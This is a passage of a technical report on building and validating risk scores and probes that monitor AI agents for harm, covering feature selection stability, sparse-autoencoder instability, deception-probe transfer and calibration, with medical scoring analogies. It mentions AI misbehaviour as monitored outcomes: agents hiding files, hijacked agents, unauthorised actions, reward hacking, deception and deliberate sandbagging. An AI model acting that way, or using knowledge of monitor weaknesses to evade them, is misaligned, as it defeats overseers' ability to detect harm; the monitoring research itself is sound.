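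A predictor does not have to be a cause. Taking painkillers does not cause endometriosis, but it is one of SAFE's six items because women with the disease take them more often. Signs that appear late can be more informative than causes because they are closer to the outcome. For example, an agent's attempt to hide a file may be a better sign of trouble than the conflict that led to it. A cause can also be a poor predictor. If a feature is equally active in harmful and harmless cases, it cannot distinguish them, even if pushing it to an extreme makes the model misbehave. Goal conflict is a milder example, since it clearly influenced behaviour in the UK AISI study but would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

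Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether their features could prevent misbehaviour, not whether they could predict it, so their results do not settle this dispute. Stage 1 compares two models, while a monitor has to compare responses from the same model. The method also needs a model that misbehaves often. If the misaligned copy had misbehaved once in 10,000 responses, testing a feature on 44 prompts would almost never have shown an improvement. The method also requires many responses, since steering two models with 500 features takes 44,000 at one response per prompt.

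Predictors that cause misbehaviour can also be gamed, at least when the developer trains against them. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misbehaviour gradually returned despite the penalty. It seems to have come back through other features in the same part of the network, and penalising those as well lowered it again. A score that relied on the original 20 features could have missed its return, which is the concern raised earlier about training a model until its risk score falls.

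A developer could use FasterRisk to find a pool of scores that predict about equally well, then use steering to choose among them. If the pool held 50 six-item scores, each differing from the best one by a single feature, the developer would have to test at most 56 features instead of 500. An effect from steering would count in a feature's favour, but the lack of one would not rule the feature out, since it could still be a useful sign of harm. A feature that predicts well but has no effect when steered deserves more suspicion if nobody can explain why it should accompany harm.

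## Whether the same predictors are selected again

FasterRisk can return dozens of scores that fit the data about equally well, so the features in the final table may depend on chance details of how the builder collected the data. *Selection stability* is how consistently the builder gets the same features when repeating the selection after changing something that should not matter. One measure, the Jaccard overlap, compares two lists of selected features by dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of six features that share four have an overlap of 4/8, or 0.5.

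Four kinds of change can alter the list:

| What changes | What can happen to the list |
|---|---|
| The sample of cases | Weak candidates enter or leave by chance |
| Which of several correlated candidates comes out ahead | One near-duplicate replaces another |
| The feature dictionary | A selected feature has no counterpart in the retrained SAE |
| The dataset | A feature that marked harm in one setting no longer does so in another |

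Collecting more cases of the same kind reduces chance differences between samples, but it does nothing about a retrained dictionary or a new dataset.

### Repeating the selection on part of the data

A builder can imitate new samples by resampling the original one. A candidate predictor's *inclusion frequency* is the share of resamples in which it is selected.

Inclusion frequencies can look like stronger evidence than they are. Estimates from bootstrap samples scatter around the estimate from the original data, so a candidate with a p-value of 0.05 passes a 5% significance test in about half of the samples. Requiring a frequency of 50%, as the SAFE team did, is therefore nearly the same as testing each candidate once at the 5% level. A frequency of 90% corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.001. Even with a 90% threshold, about 115 of 96,000 useless SAE features would pass if a builder tested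 them one at a time.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a procedure that limits the number of false selections:

1. Draw a random half of the cases.
2. Run a selection method such as the lasso until it has picked q features.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 100, and calculate each feature's inclusion frequency.
4. Keep the features with a frequency of at least π.

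If p is the number of candidates and V is the number of useless features that the builder keeps, then under two assumptions

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

The bound follows from comparing pairs of halves that do not overlap. The lasso picks q of the p features each time, so the chance that it picks a given useless feature is at most q/p in one half and at most (q/p)² in both halves of a pair. If the lasso picks a feature in a share π of all halves, it must pick it in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs. For example, a feature picked in 90% of halves must be picked in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. For a useless feature, the expected share of such pairs is at most (q/p)², so the chance that the share reaches 2π − 1 is at most (q/p)² / (2π − 1). Adding this up over at most p useless features gives the bound.

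For a dictionary of 16,384 features with q = 50 and π = 0.9, the bound is 2,500 / (0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.19. A builder repeating this on five fresh datasets should expect to keep at most about one useless feature in total. Lowering π to 0.6 raises the bound to 0.76, and at π = 0.5 there is no guarantee. A smaller q also lowers the bound, but *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends making q large enough to leave room for every feature that matters.

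Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six promising genes, so they knew the shuffled ones were useless. When they used cross-validation to set the lasso's penalty, the model included 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by inclusion frequency instead, the top four were all unshuffled. With a version of the lasso that also varies the penalty on each gene at random, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

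The bound limits false selections but does not guarantee that the method finds the real predictors. With a dozen harmful cases, each half of the data contains about six, so a real predictor may often miss the top 50 of 16,384 candidates. At a threshold of 90%, the builder could easily select no predictors.

#### What the bound assumes

One assumption is that the selection method does no worse than random guessing. The other is that the useless features are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that the lasso is as likely to pick one as another. Correlated features break the second assumption. In the example above, the lasso picks each feature in 0.3% of the halves on average, but it may pick a useless feature far more often if that feature usually accompanies a real sign of harm.

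*Variable selection with error control* (2011) removes both assumptions by instead bounding the number of selected features that the method would rarely pick from half of the data. This bound therefore does not protect against a useless feature that the method picks nearly every time.

The five fixed phrases in AgentDojo appeared in almost every hijacked run and in no harmless one, so they would pass at almost any threshold. A high inclusion frequency is good evidence that a feature is not a fluke of the sample, but the feature could still be an artefact of how the dataset was made.

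The argument about pairs of halves also requires independent cases. If the derivation set contains 20 rewrites of each harmful request, both halves will include versions of the same requests, and the lasso may select the same accidental features in both. In that case, the builder should put all rewrites of a request in the same half.

### When correlated features split the vote

Correlation can also make stability selection miss the best predictors. Suppose ten SAE features are noisy versions of the same signal. The lasso tends to pick one of them, roughly at random, so each has an inclusion frequency of about 10%. A 90% threshold excludes all ten, even though the lasso picked one of them nearly every time.

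In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) proved that this happens in a simple case with two near-identical features. They also simulated 200 cases with ten noisy versions of a strong signal, ten weaker predictors and 80 useless features. Any one of the noisy versions would have been a better choice than any weaker predictor or useless feature, but many of the weaker predictors were selected more often. For most list sizes, models built from these rankings predicted worse than the plain lasso. Bolasso, a bootstrap method that *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) describes, would be even more vulnerable because it keeps only the features that the lasso picks in every sample.

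Faletto and Bien solve this by grouping highly correlated features and counting the halves in which the lasso picks at least one member of the group. In the example with ten features, the group's frequency would be close to 100%. The builder then replaces the group with an average that gives more weight to the members the lasso picked more often. An average of ten activations is hard to explain in a points table, so the builder of a compact score might prefer a single member of the group and accept a small loss of accuracy.

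SAE dictionaries often contain groups like this. Barez and colleagues describe duplicate features, which encode nearly the same concept and tend to be active together. They also describe *absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with S may be inactive on "short" because a feature for that word is active instead. A score that uses only the general feature would miss these cases. Counting a group as present when any member is active would catch them, provided the builder knows which features belong together. Correlation alone may not reveal this, because the general feature is inactive when the specific one is active.

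### Retraining the dictionary

SAE training starts from random numbers that depend on a setting called the *seed*, so a feature in a points table may not exist in a dictionary trained with another seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature from one SAE reappears in another. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on activations from GPT-2, an old and small language model. They counted a feature as reappearing if the other SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

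The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to this average. About half reappeared in at least 95%, and 8% to 10% reappeared in at most 5%. A developer who retrains an SAE on new text may see fewer features reappear, because all 96 runs used the same data in the same order.

The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Many responded to word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while the stable features more often responded to phrases and to how words function in a sentence. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's next-word predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features.

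#### The same space with different axes

An SAE may fail to find a feature again because it represents the same information differently. Similarly, one person might describe positions on a table using arrows along its edges, and another using slanted arrows. The arrows differ, but either set can be combined to reach every position on the table, which means the two sets span the same *subspace*.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own subspace did. They also created artificial data in which some of the true features lay in the same plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but individual features from it reappeared only about 25% of the time. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

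A score could use a subspace instead of a single feature, for instance by fitting one direction within it to the harmful cases. Such an item would probably be more stable under retraining, but it would no longer have a simple label such as "mentions a password".

#### Whether more training data helps

More data helps, but individual features need much more of it to stabilise than the SAE's overall performance does. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, where it remained after 10 billion tokens of SAE training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Their test was stricter than the one Gerasimov and colleagues used, because a feature passed only if it had a one-to-one match, with a similarity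 of at least 0.7, in both the direction the SAE reads and the direction it writes. The table gives the share of features that passed for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even with 5 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, and the best single feature for a given concept was about as accurate. A developer who checked only these measures would not notice that most of the features were different. Looser matches can also be misleading. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while the matched reference feature responded to mathematical expressions and code.

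Changing the training method can also improve stability. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M, a very small research model. Under a similarly strict test, fewer than 2% of features matched. With a penalty on large weights, about 35% of the features that remained in use matched, but the penalty had disabled most of the dictionary. In one setting, only about 1,700 of 16,384 features remained, so the number of matching features rose far less than the percentage did, from at most 330 to around 600.

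#### Scores that use individual features

Suppose a score uses six SAE features that each have a 75% chance of reappearing when the SAE is retrained. If these chances are independent, all six will reappear only 18% of the time. With a 95% chance each, all six will reappear 74% of the time. Before selecting predictors, a builder could therefore train several SAEs and discard the features that appear in only one or two.

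Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across SAEs. After brief additional training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and was slightly more accurate at identifying a concept from a single feature (67.3% compared with 65.6%).

Plausible labels can't replace this check. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the resulting features were stable, but their automatic labels could still score well.

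Retraining does not affect a score while the developer keeps using the same SAE with the same model. It matters when the developer updates the model and trains a new SAE for it, or when an outside researcher tries to reproduce the selection. Feature number 9,214 in the old dictionary is unrelated to number 9,214 in the new one, so the developer should save each feature's direction as well as its number and label.

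Rare features are the greatest concern. A feature that is active only during a rare kind of harm could have a very high likelihood ratio, but learning it would barely reduce an SAE's average reconstruction error. Barez and colleagues report that frequent, clear features tend to be stable while rare or context-specific ones vary. However, many of the unstable features in GPT-2 were word fragments, so features for rare harm could be more stable than their frequency suggests. The builder would have to test the particular features in the score. Barez and colleagues suggest that a probe trained directly on labelled examples may be more dependable when the builder already knows what behaviour to look for.

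### Finding directions that carry over to new data

A builder can keep the dictionary fixed and still get a different list of predictors from another dataset. Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined this with deception probes in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an opportunity to lie. GPT-4o labelled 59 of the responses honest, 172 deceptive and 140 ambiguous, and Yoo and Skapars excluded the ambiguous ones.

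They tested the probes on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model plays a trader and decides whether to admit using inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this and now has to confirm that it did nothing wrong. In Sandbagging, it is told to do badly on some tasks deliberately.

Yoo and Skapars used *principal components*, the directions along which the activations in the training data vary most, instead of SAE features. They kept the top 100 and compared several ways of choosing a subset. The probe's weights came from the role-playing data, except in the last column of the table, which shows the AUROC of a probe trained on the test dataset's own labels using all 100 components.

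| Test dataset | Honest / deceptive | All activations | Subset chosen by a language model | Subset chosen with test labels | Probe trained on test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 194 / 61 | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 375 / 246 | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

On Insider Trading Confirm, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

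Yoo and Skapars used test labels to choose a subset of components. They repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on part of the test dataset, then measured the result on the rest. The subsets averaged 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset. A builder would have no such labels for a new deployment, so these results are an upper limit on what selection could achieve. They show that the role-playing data contained enough information for a much better probe, and that the ordinary probe had put its weight on the wrong directions. A probe restricted to the components with the largest weights did about as badly as one that used all the activations.

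Yoo and Skapars used GPT-5-mini to choose components without test labels. For each component, the model read the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that it rated 6, the highest rating it gave, in two separate rounds. One of these contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. Using the 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the upper limit on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. An AUROC of 0.662 is still far too low for detecting rare harm.

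The study gives little support for a single set of directions for deception in general. When Yoo and Skapars used all the test labels, the search selected 13, 7 and 15 components for the three datasets. Five components were selected for two datasets and none for all three. Random selections of the same sizes would have about four such overlaps, so the agreement is hardly better than chance. Some of the disagreement may arise because several subsets could work equally well on the same dataset. The ratings were also imperfect. GPT-5-mini gave one of the five shared components only a 3, because the component seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates.

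The results come from one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars also did not test whether changing the components would change the model's behaviour, so the descriptions may not explain why a component worked.

### Stable predictions from unstable predictors

A builder might reply that the list of features does not matter as long as the probabilities stay the same. Suppose two scores are identical except that one gives two points for feature A and the other gives two points for feature B instead. Their totals differ only when exactly one of the two features is present. If A and B are near-duplicates, there are few such cases, and the builder can use either. The noisy versions of one signal in Faletto and Bien's simulation are interchangeable in this sense. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs with mostly different features identified concepts about equally well, which also supports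 the reply.

However, overall agreement is a poor test when harm is rare. If two scores classify 99.9% of a million conversations the same way, they disagree on 1,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only 100 of the million conversations are harmful, and the two scores could disagree on all of them. The builder should therefore compare the scores on the harmful cases and on the cases that either score flags.

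Two features can also be interchangeable in one population but not in another. Suppose feature A responds to an English phrase about avoiding an approval step, and feature B responds to the same idea in any language. In English conversations, each appears in 60% of harmful cases and 0.5% of harmless ones, nearly always together. Both have a likelihood ratio of 120, and the lasso picks one or the other more or less at random. In French conversations, B still appears in 60% of harmful cases, but A never appears. A score that includes A instead of B therefore misses this sign in French, and resampling the English data would not reveal the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues saw the same failure in practice when the "living room" feature stopped working on their translated texts.

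The performance of FasterRisk's two mammography scores could diverge in a similar way, because one uses an age of 45 or more where the other uses an oval shape. In a clinic that screens only women over 45, every patient would get the point for age, so only the score with the oval shape could still use that item to tell patients apart.

Before having any labels from the new setting, a builder can run every score in the pool on a sample of the new conversations to see where the scores disagree. People can then read those conversations to find out which feature has stopped working. But if every score depends on the same artefact, the scores will agree with one another and all be wrong, and only labelled cases from the new setting can reveal that.

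## Testing a score on cases it was not built from

A test can reveal that a score relies on an artefact of its derivation set only if the test cases lack that artefact. What a test shows therefore depends on how its cases differ from the derivation set. The table lists seven tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What is new | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
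| Random split | The individual cases | Weights fitted to chance details | Artefacts found throughout the dataset |
| Bootstrap correction | Nothing, only redrawn samples | The same, without setting cases aside | The same artefacts |
| Held-out dataset | The source of the cases | Markers left by how someone made the first dataset | Errors of a judge that labelled both datasets |
| Held-out behaviour | The kind of harm | Features that detect only one kind | Differences between models |
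| Held-out model family | The model that acts | Features tied to one developer's training methods | Changes after release |
| Later period | Users, tools and model versions | Drift over time | Differences between services |
| Independent team | The testers, and often the data and the outcome definition | Choices that favoured the builders | Failures in settings that nobody tested |

The order is not strict, because an outside team that reruns the builders' own test cases learns less than builders who try their score on another company's agents. When a score is computed from a model's activations, its features do not carry over to another model, so a test on a new model family checks the method for building the score rather than the finished score.

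Random splits are popular because they need no new data, but they can be badly misleading. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a neural network trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays, which had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split. When researchers compared fractured and healthy hips from similar patients, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on scanner model, order priority and other details of how the hospital worked, it fell to 0.52, which is close to chance. The network had apparently relied mostly on patient and hospital details rather than on the appearance of the hip.

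The bootstrap correction estimates overfitting without setting aside any cases for testing. The builder draws a bootstrap sample, builds a score from it, and measures the AUROC both on that sample and on the original data. The AUROC is usually higher on the bootstrap sample. The average gap over a few hundred samples estimates how much the original score's AUROC on the derivation set overstates its performance. If that AUROC is 0.85 and the average gap is 0.06, the corrected AUROC is 0.79. With 40 harmful cases, this is better than a random split, which might leave only ten of them for the test.

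### Repeating the selection inside every fold

In each round of cross-validation, the builder holds back a different part of the data, called a fold, for testing. This works only if the builder repeats every step that uses the outcome labels, including the choice of features, in each round.

Suppose a builder has 50 harmful cases, 50 harmless ones and 96,000 candidate SAE features, none of them related to harm. With so many candidates, a few will differ between the two groups by more than four standard errors by chance. The builder uses all 100 cases to pick the six features with the largest differences, and only then cross-validates the weights. The resulting score can't predict harm, but if the features are independent and normally distributed, its AUROC will be roughly 0.9 because the builder also used the held-out cases to choose the features. If the builder had picked six features afresh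 from each set of training folds, the average AUROC would have been close to 0.5.

Bazna and Okumuş's delirium score lost 0.056 of AUROC under this stricter procedure, with only 50 candidate features. The same rule applies to the cut-offs that turn continuous features into yes-or-no items, the penalty, the multiplier and the choice of layer. Each fold may select different features, so the result measures how well the building procedure works, not how well any particular list of features does.

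### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

A score that passes one kind of check can fail another. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates harmful from harmless cases, which AUROC measures. To check calibration, the tester fits a second logistic regression to the new cases:

log odds of harm = α + β × (log odds that the score predicts)

Here β is the *calibration slope*. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5, two cases whose predicted odds differ 100-fold have actual odds that differ 10-fold. The *calibration intercept* is the value of α when the tester fixes β at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means the predictions are too low on average. *Threshold transfer* is whether a cut-off chosen on old data has about the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on new data.

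Collins and colleagues warn that a score's calibration is more likely than its discrimination to worsen on new data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Researchers applied it to 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

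Surgeons may have accepted riskier patients as anaesthesia and aftercare improved, so predicted risk rose while deaths fell. A developer could likewise see predicted risk rise while misuse falls after giving agents wider permissions and training them to misuse permissions less. The intent score that Luo and colleagues tested kept a fair AUROC on unfamiliar prompts, but its probabilities became badly wrong.

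### Recalibrating the points table

The invented score for agents gives odds of 1 to 10,000 at zero points, and each point doubles the odds. Suppose the developer uses the score at a second company, where every action's odds of being unauthorised are four times what the score predicts. The company's agents take a million actions, and for simplicity only five different point totals occur among them.

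| Total | Actions | Predicted unauthorised | Observed unauthorised | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 90 | 360 | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 80,000 | 64 | 255 | 0.08% | 0.32% |
| 5 | 15,000 | 48 | 190 | 0.32% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 4,000 | 51 | 195 | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 49 | 170 | 4.9% | 17% |

The AUROC is 0.82, the same as it would be if the old probabilities were right. But the score predicts about 300 unauthorised actions, and 1,170 occur. The developer can correct this by changing only the intercept, a, and keeping the items and their points. For a rare outcome, the change needed is close to ln(observed / predicted), which is 1.36 here. The exact change that makes the two totals match is ln 4, or 1.39, which raises a from −9.21 to −7.82.

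A fourfold increase in the odds corresponds to two points. With a break-even probability of 1%, the developer should therefore start blocking at 5 points instead of 7. Estimating the new intercept takes fairly little data. With 25 harmful cases from a random sample, the corrected odds should be within a factor of about 1.5 of the truth.

Changing the intercept is not enough when the slope is wrong. Suppose that a third company has the same mixture of totals, but each point multiplies the odds by only 1.41, and the number of unauthorised actions happens to match the 300 predicted. A developer who compared only the totals would find nothing to correct. But an action with 7 points has a 0.27% chance of being unauthorised instead of 1.3%, and one with 9 points has a 0.53% chance instead of 4.9%, so neither is worth blocking. The developer has to refit a and c together, which halves c and raises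 a to −8.35. Refitting corrects the probabilities but cannot improve the ranking, so the AUROC at this company stays at only 0.60.

Refitting both numbers also fails if a single item stops working. The item worth four points depends on the agent's written reasoning. If a new model's reasoning is hidden, no agent will receive those points, and dangerous actions will have the same totals as harmless ones. Raising every predicted probability would not separate them again. The developer would need a replacement item and enough harmful cases to estimate its weight.

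### The Epic Sepsis Model

One widely used medical score did much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model, made by the patient-records software company Epic Systems, to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 was a penalised regression with fixed coefficients, so it had the form of an ordinary risk score.

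*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

| Measure | Epic's figure | Michigan, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Stays with an alert | – | 18% |
| Sepsis cases missed | – | 67% |
| Precision of an alert | – | 12% |

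These results give a likelihood ratio of about 2. The model also found few patients whom doctors had overlooked. In 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, it raised the alarm and the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering laboratory tests. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria closer to the official ones and dropped scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

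AI developers could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a company labels conversations as harmful when its safety staff intervened, and records the time of the intervention as the time of the harm. A score could then do well by detecting signs that staff were already suspicious, but fail on harmful conversations that staff missed.

Later tests gave different results at different hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites an even wider range, from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital that relied on one published test could have concluded either that the score was no better than chance or that it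 worked well.

Epic has since released a second version, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. The new version is a different kind of model that trains on local data, so the improvement does not show that a fixed score can work everywhere. Version 2 still has low precision and produces many alerts.

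#### What a prediction study should report

Two pieces of medical guidance, both updates of older versions, now cover machine learning. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction studies, and PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging how far to trust them. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that, under the original TRIPOD, researchers should define every predictor and make the model available so that others can test it. TRIPOD+AI adds more on fairness and on access to data and code.

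PROBAST covers four areas: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Patel and colleagues rated a study at low risk of bias only if it did well in all four. PROBAST+AI keeps these areas and has separate questions for building a model and testing it.

The four areas also suit a score for AI behaviour. Under participants, a reader would ask whether the harmful and harmless cases came from the same source, and under predictors, whether each feature was available before the harm. Under outcome, the reader would ask who or what applied the labels, and whether it could see the features. Under analysis, the reader would check whether selection was done inside every fold, whether there were enough harmful cases, and whether calibration was reported. The reward-hacking monitor built by Wilhelm and colleagues would do badly on outcome because of its training labels.

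### Probes trained on invented conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* provides one of the better AI examples of testing on held-out datasets. It trained its probes on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o, half describing serious situations and half minor ones, and tested them on six other datasets, which included medical notes, conversations with AI assistants, and prompts that people wrote to attack a model. The best probe's mean AUROC was above 0.95 on the development portions of four datasets, which had been used to choose among designs, and 0.916 on the test portions of all six.

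The two datasets with no development portion are the cleanest test. The probes beat every language-model monitor except the largest on the attack prompts, but did worse than nearly all of them on texts about mental health. The team could not explain the poor result. The probes also generally underestimated the stakes, and their probabilities were especially poorly calibrated for the mental-health texts.

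The average AUROC also looks better than the results at a strict cut-off. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe's likelihood ratio was therefore 43, which is far too low for a final decision about rare harm.

The test was easier than a real deployment because the team discarded ambiguous texts and balanced each dataset so that half the cases were high-stakes. GPT-4o both wrote the training data and labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

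Adding just 32 labelled examples from a new dataset's development portion improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the strongest prompted language model. The synthetic data remained useful even when the team added 256 real examples.

If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a developer would have to search about 160,000 of them to find the 16 harmful examples needed for a balanced set of 32. Retraining also creates a new score, so the developer needs other harmful cases to test it.

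### A threshold fixed on clean prompts

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, directly test threshold transfer. They trained elastic-net classifiers for harmful prompts on SAE features from two models. They grouped near-duplicate prompts before splitting the data, so that versions of one request could not appear in both the training and test sets. They fixed the weights and the threshold before altering any prompts.

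The threshold allowed at most 5% false alarms on the validation prompts. The table shows the results on 300 unaltered test prompts, half of them harmful, and on altered versions of them.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features with a weight | 415 | 862 |
| AUROC, unaltered | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| False-positive rate, unaltered | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Harmful prompts missed, unaltered | 23.3% | 33.3% |
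| AUROC, altered | 0.926–0.938 | 0.906–0.923 |
| Decisions that changed | 4.2–8.0% | 5.5–9.5% |

The false-positive rates are above the 5% target even before any alteration, but this could easily be chance. A rate of 7.3% is 11 false alarms in 150 harmless prompts, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 13%.

The alterations were mild and were not meant to defeat the classifier. They included adding an irrelevant sentence before the request, a label such as "Prompt:", or extra punctuation, and replacing a minor word. They changed up to one decision in ten but hardly affected the AUROC. For Gemma, adding a label or something similar before the prompt reversed 8% of the decisions, while the AUROC fell only from 0.941 to 0.935.

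A shift in the whole distribution of scores could explain part of this. In Gemma, added context and labels moved both harmless and harmful prompts towards the "harmful" side, compared with small edits to the wording. Such a shift acts like a change of intercept, preserving most of the ranking but pushing harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. Prompts that began close to the threshold were the most likely to be misclassified repeatedly after alteration.

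These classifiers are not compact. Mei and Ma also show that about 20 features can account for much of the change in a prompt's score, but they choose a different 20 for each prompt and need the unaltered prompt for comparison, which a monitor would not have. The test is also weaker than one on a new dataset, because every altered prompt came from the same collection as the training data. The performance of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors of hijacked agents fell to chance when they were tested on a new dataset.

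### How many harmful cases a test needs

The precision of a test depends mostly on the number of harmful cases in it. If the score catches a share s of H harmful cases, the standard error of its sensitivity is

SE = √(s × (1 − s) / H)

The table gives 95% intervals for a score that catches 80% of the harmful cases and has an AUROC of 0.80, assuming many more harmless cases than harmful ones. The fourth column shows how far the true number of harmful cases could plausibly be from the observed number. This uncertainty limits any check of the calibration intercept.

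| Harmful cases | Sensitivity | AUROC | Error in the base rate | Random sample needed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 0.63–0.97 | Factor of 1.9 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 0.73–0.87 | Factor of 1.3 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 0.75–0.85 | Factor of 1.2 | 1 million |
| 200 | 74–85% | 0.76–0.84 | Factor of 1.15 | 2 million |
| 400 | 76–84% | 0.77–0.83 | Factor of 1.1 | 4 million |

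With ten harmful cases, the test cannot distinguish an excellent score from a poor one. The rule of thumb in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* is 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, which agrees with the table. That number applies to each population separately, so developers who want to know whether a score works equally well on four model families need at least 100 harmful cases from each.

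An enriched sample can provide the cases for estimating sensitivity and AUROC, as long as nobody chose those cases by their features, but it is not enough for checking the score's probabilities. If people label only the conversations that the score flags, they cannot estimate its sensitivity, because they never see the harmful conversations it missed.

Estimating the false-positive rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 false alarms, the same number of events as for the base rate. This takes 9,600 harmless cases if the rate is 1%, and 1.2 million if it is 0.008%, the rate needed for 50% precision in the earlier example.

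### Whether a score is ever validated

Even a test with enough cases shows how a score performs in only one population at one time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that nobody should call a model "validated", because populations differ between places, people measure predictors and outcomes differently, and populations and measurements both change over time. We should therefore expect performance to vary, even after a good result in one place.

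This variation can be large. Researchers tested a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its AUROC averaged 0.77, with an expected range of 0.63 to 0.87 in a new group. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with an expected range of 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting the model could not know in advance whether it would overstate the risk of death about fourfold or understate it by almost half.

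One can object that this standard is impossible to meet. No amount of testing proves that a bridge or a drug will work in all future conditions, but engineers and doctors still have to decide whether to use it. The paper partly accepts this. It says good results from dozens of varied places would be reassuring, although they would guarantee nothing about the next one. It recommends testing in many settings, reporting how much the results vary, and running a local test before use.

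Researchers define "external validation" differently, which causes confusion. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviewed seven models for patients with an infection caused by dialysis. One of the seven had an external validation by a strict definition, and three did by a looser one. None had a complete report on calibration.

AUROC can fall on new cases even if the score has not become worse, because any score separates cases less well when they are more alike. Across 104 models for heart disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data, and about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. Similarly, a monitor will separate bomb-making requests from cake recipes more easily than from questions about mining explosives.

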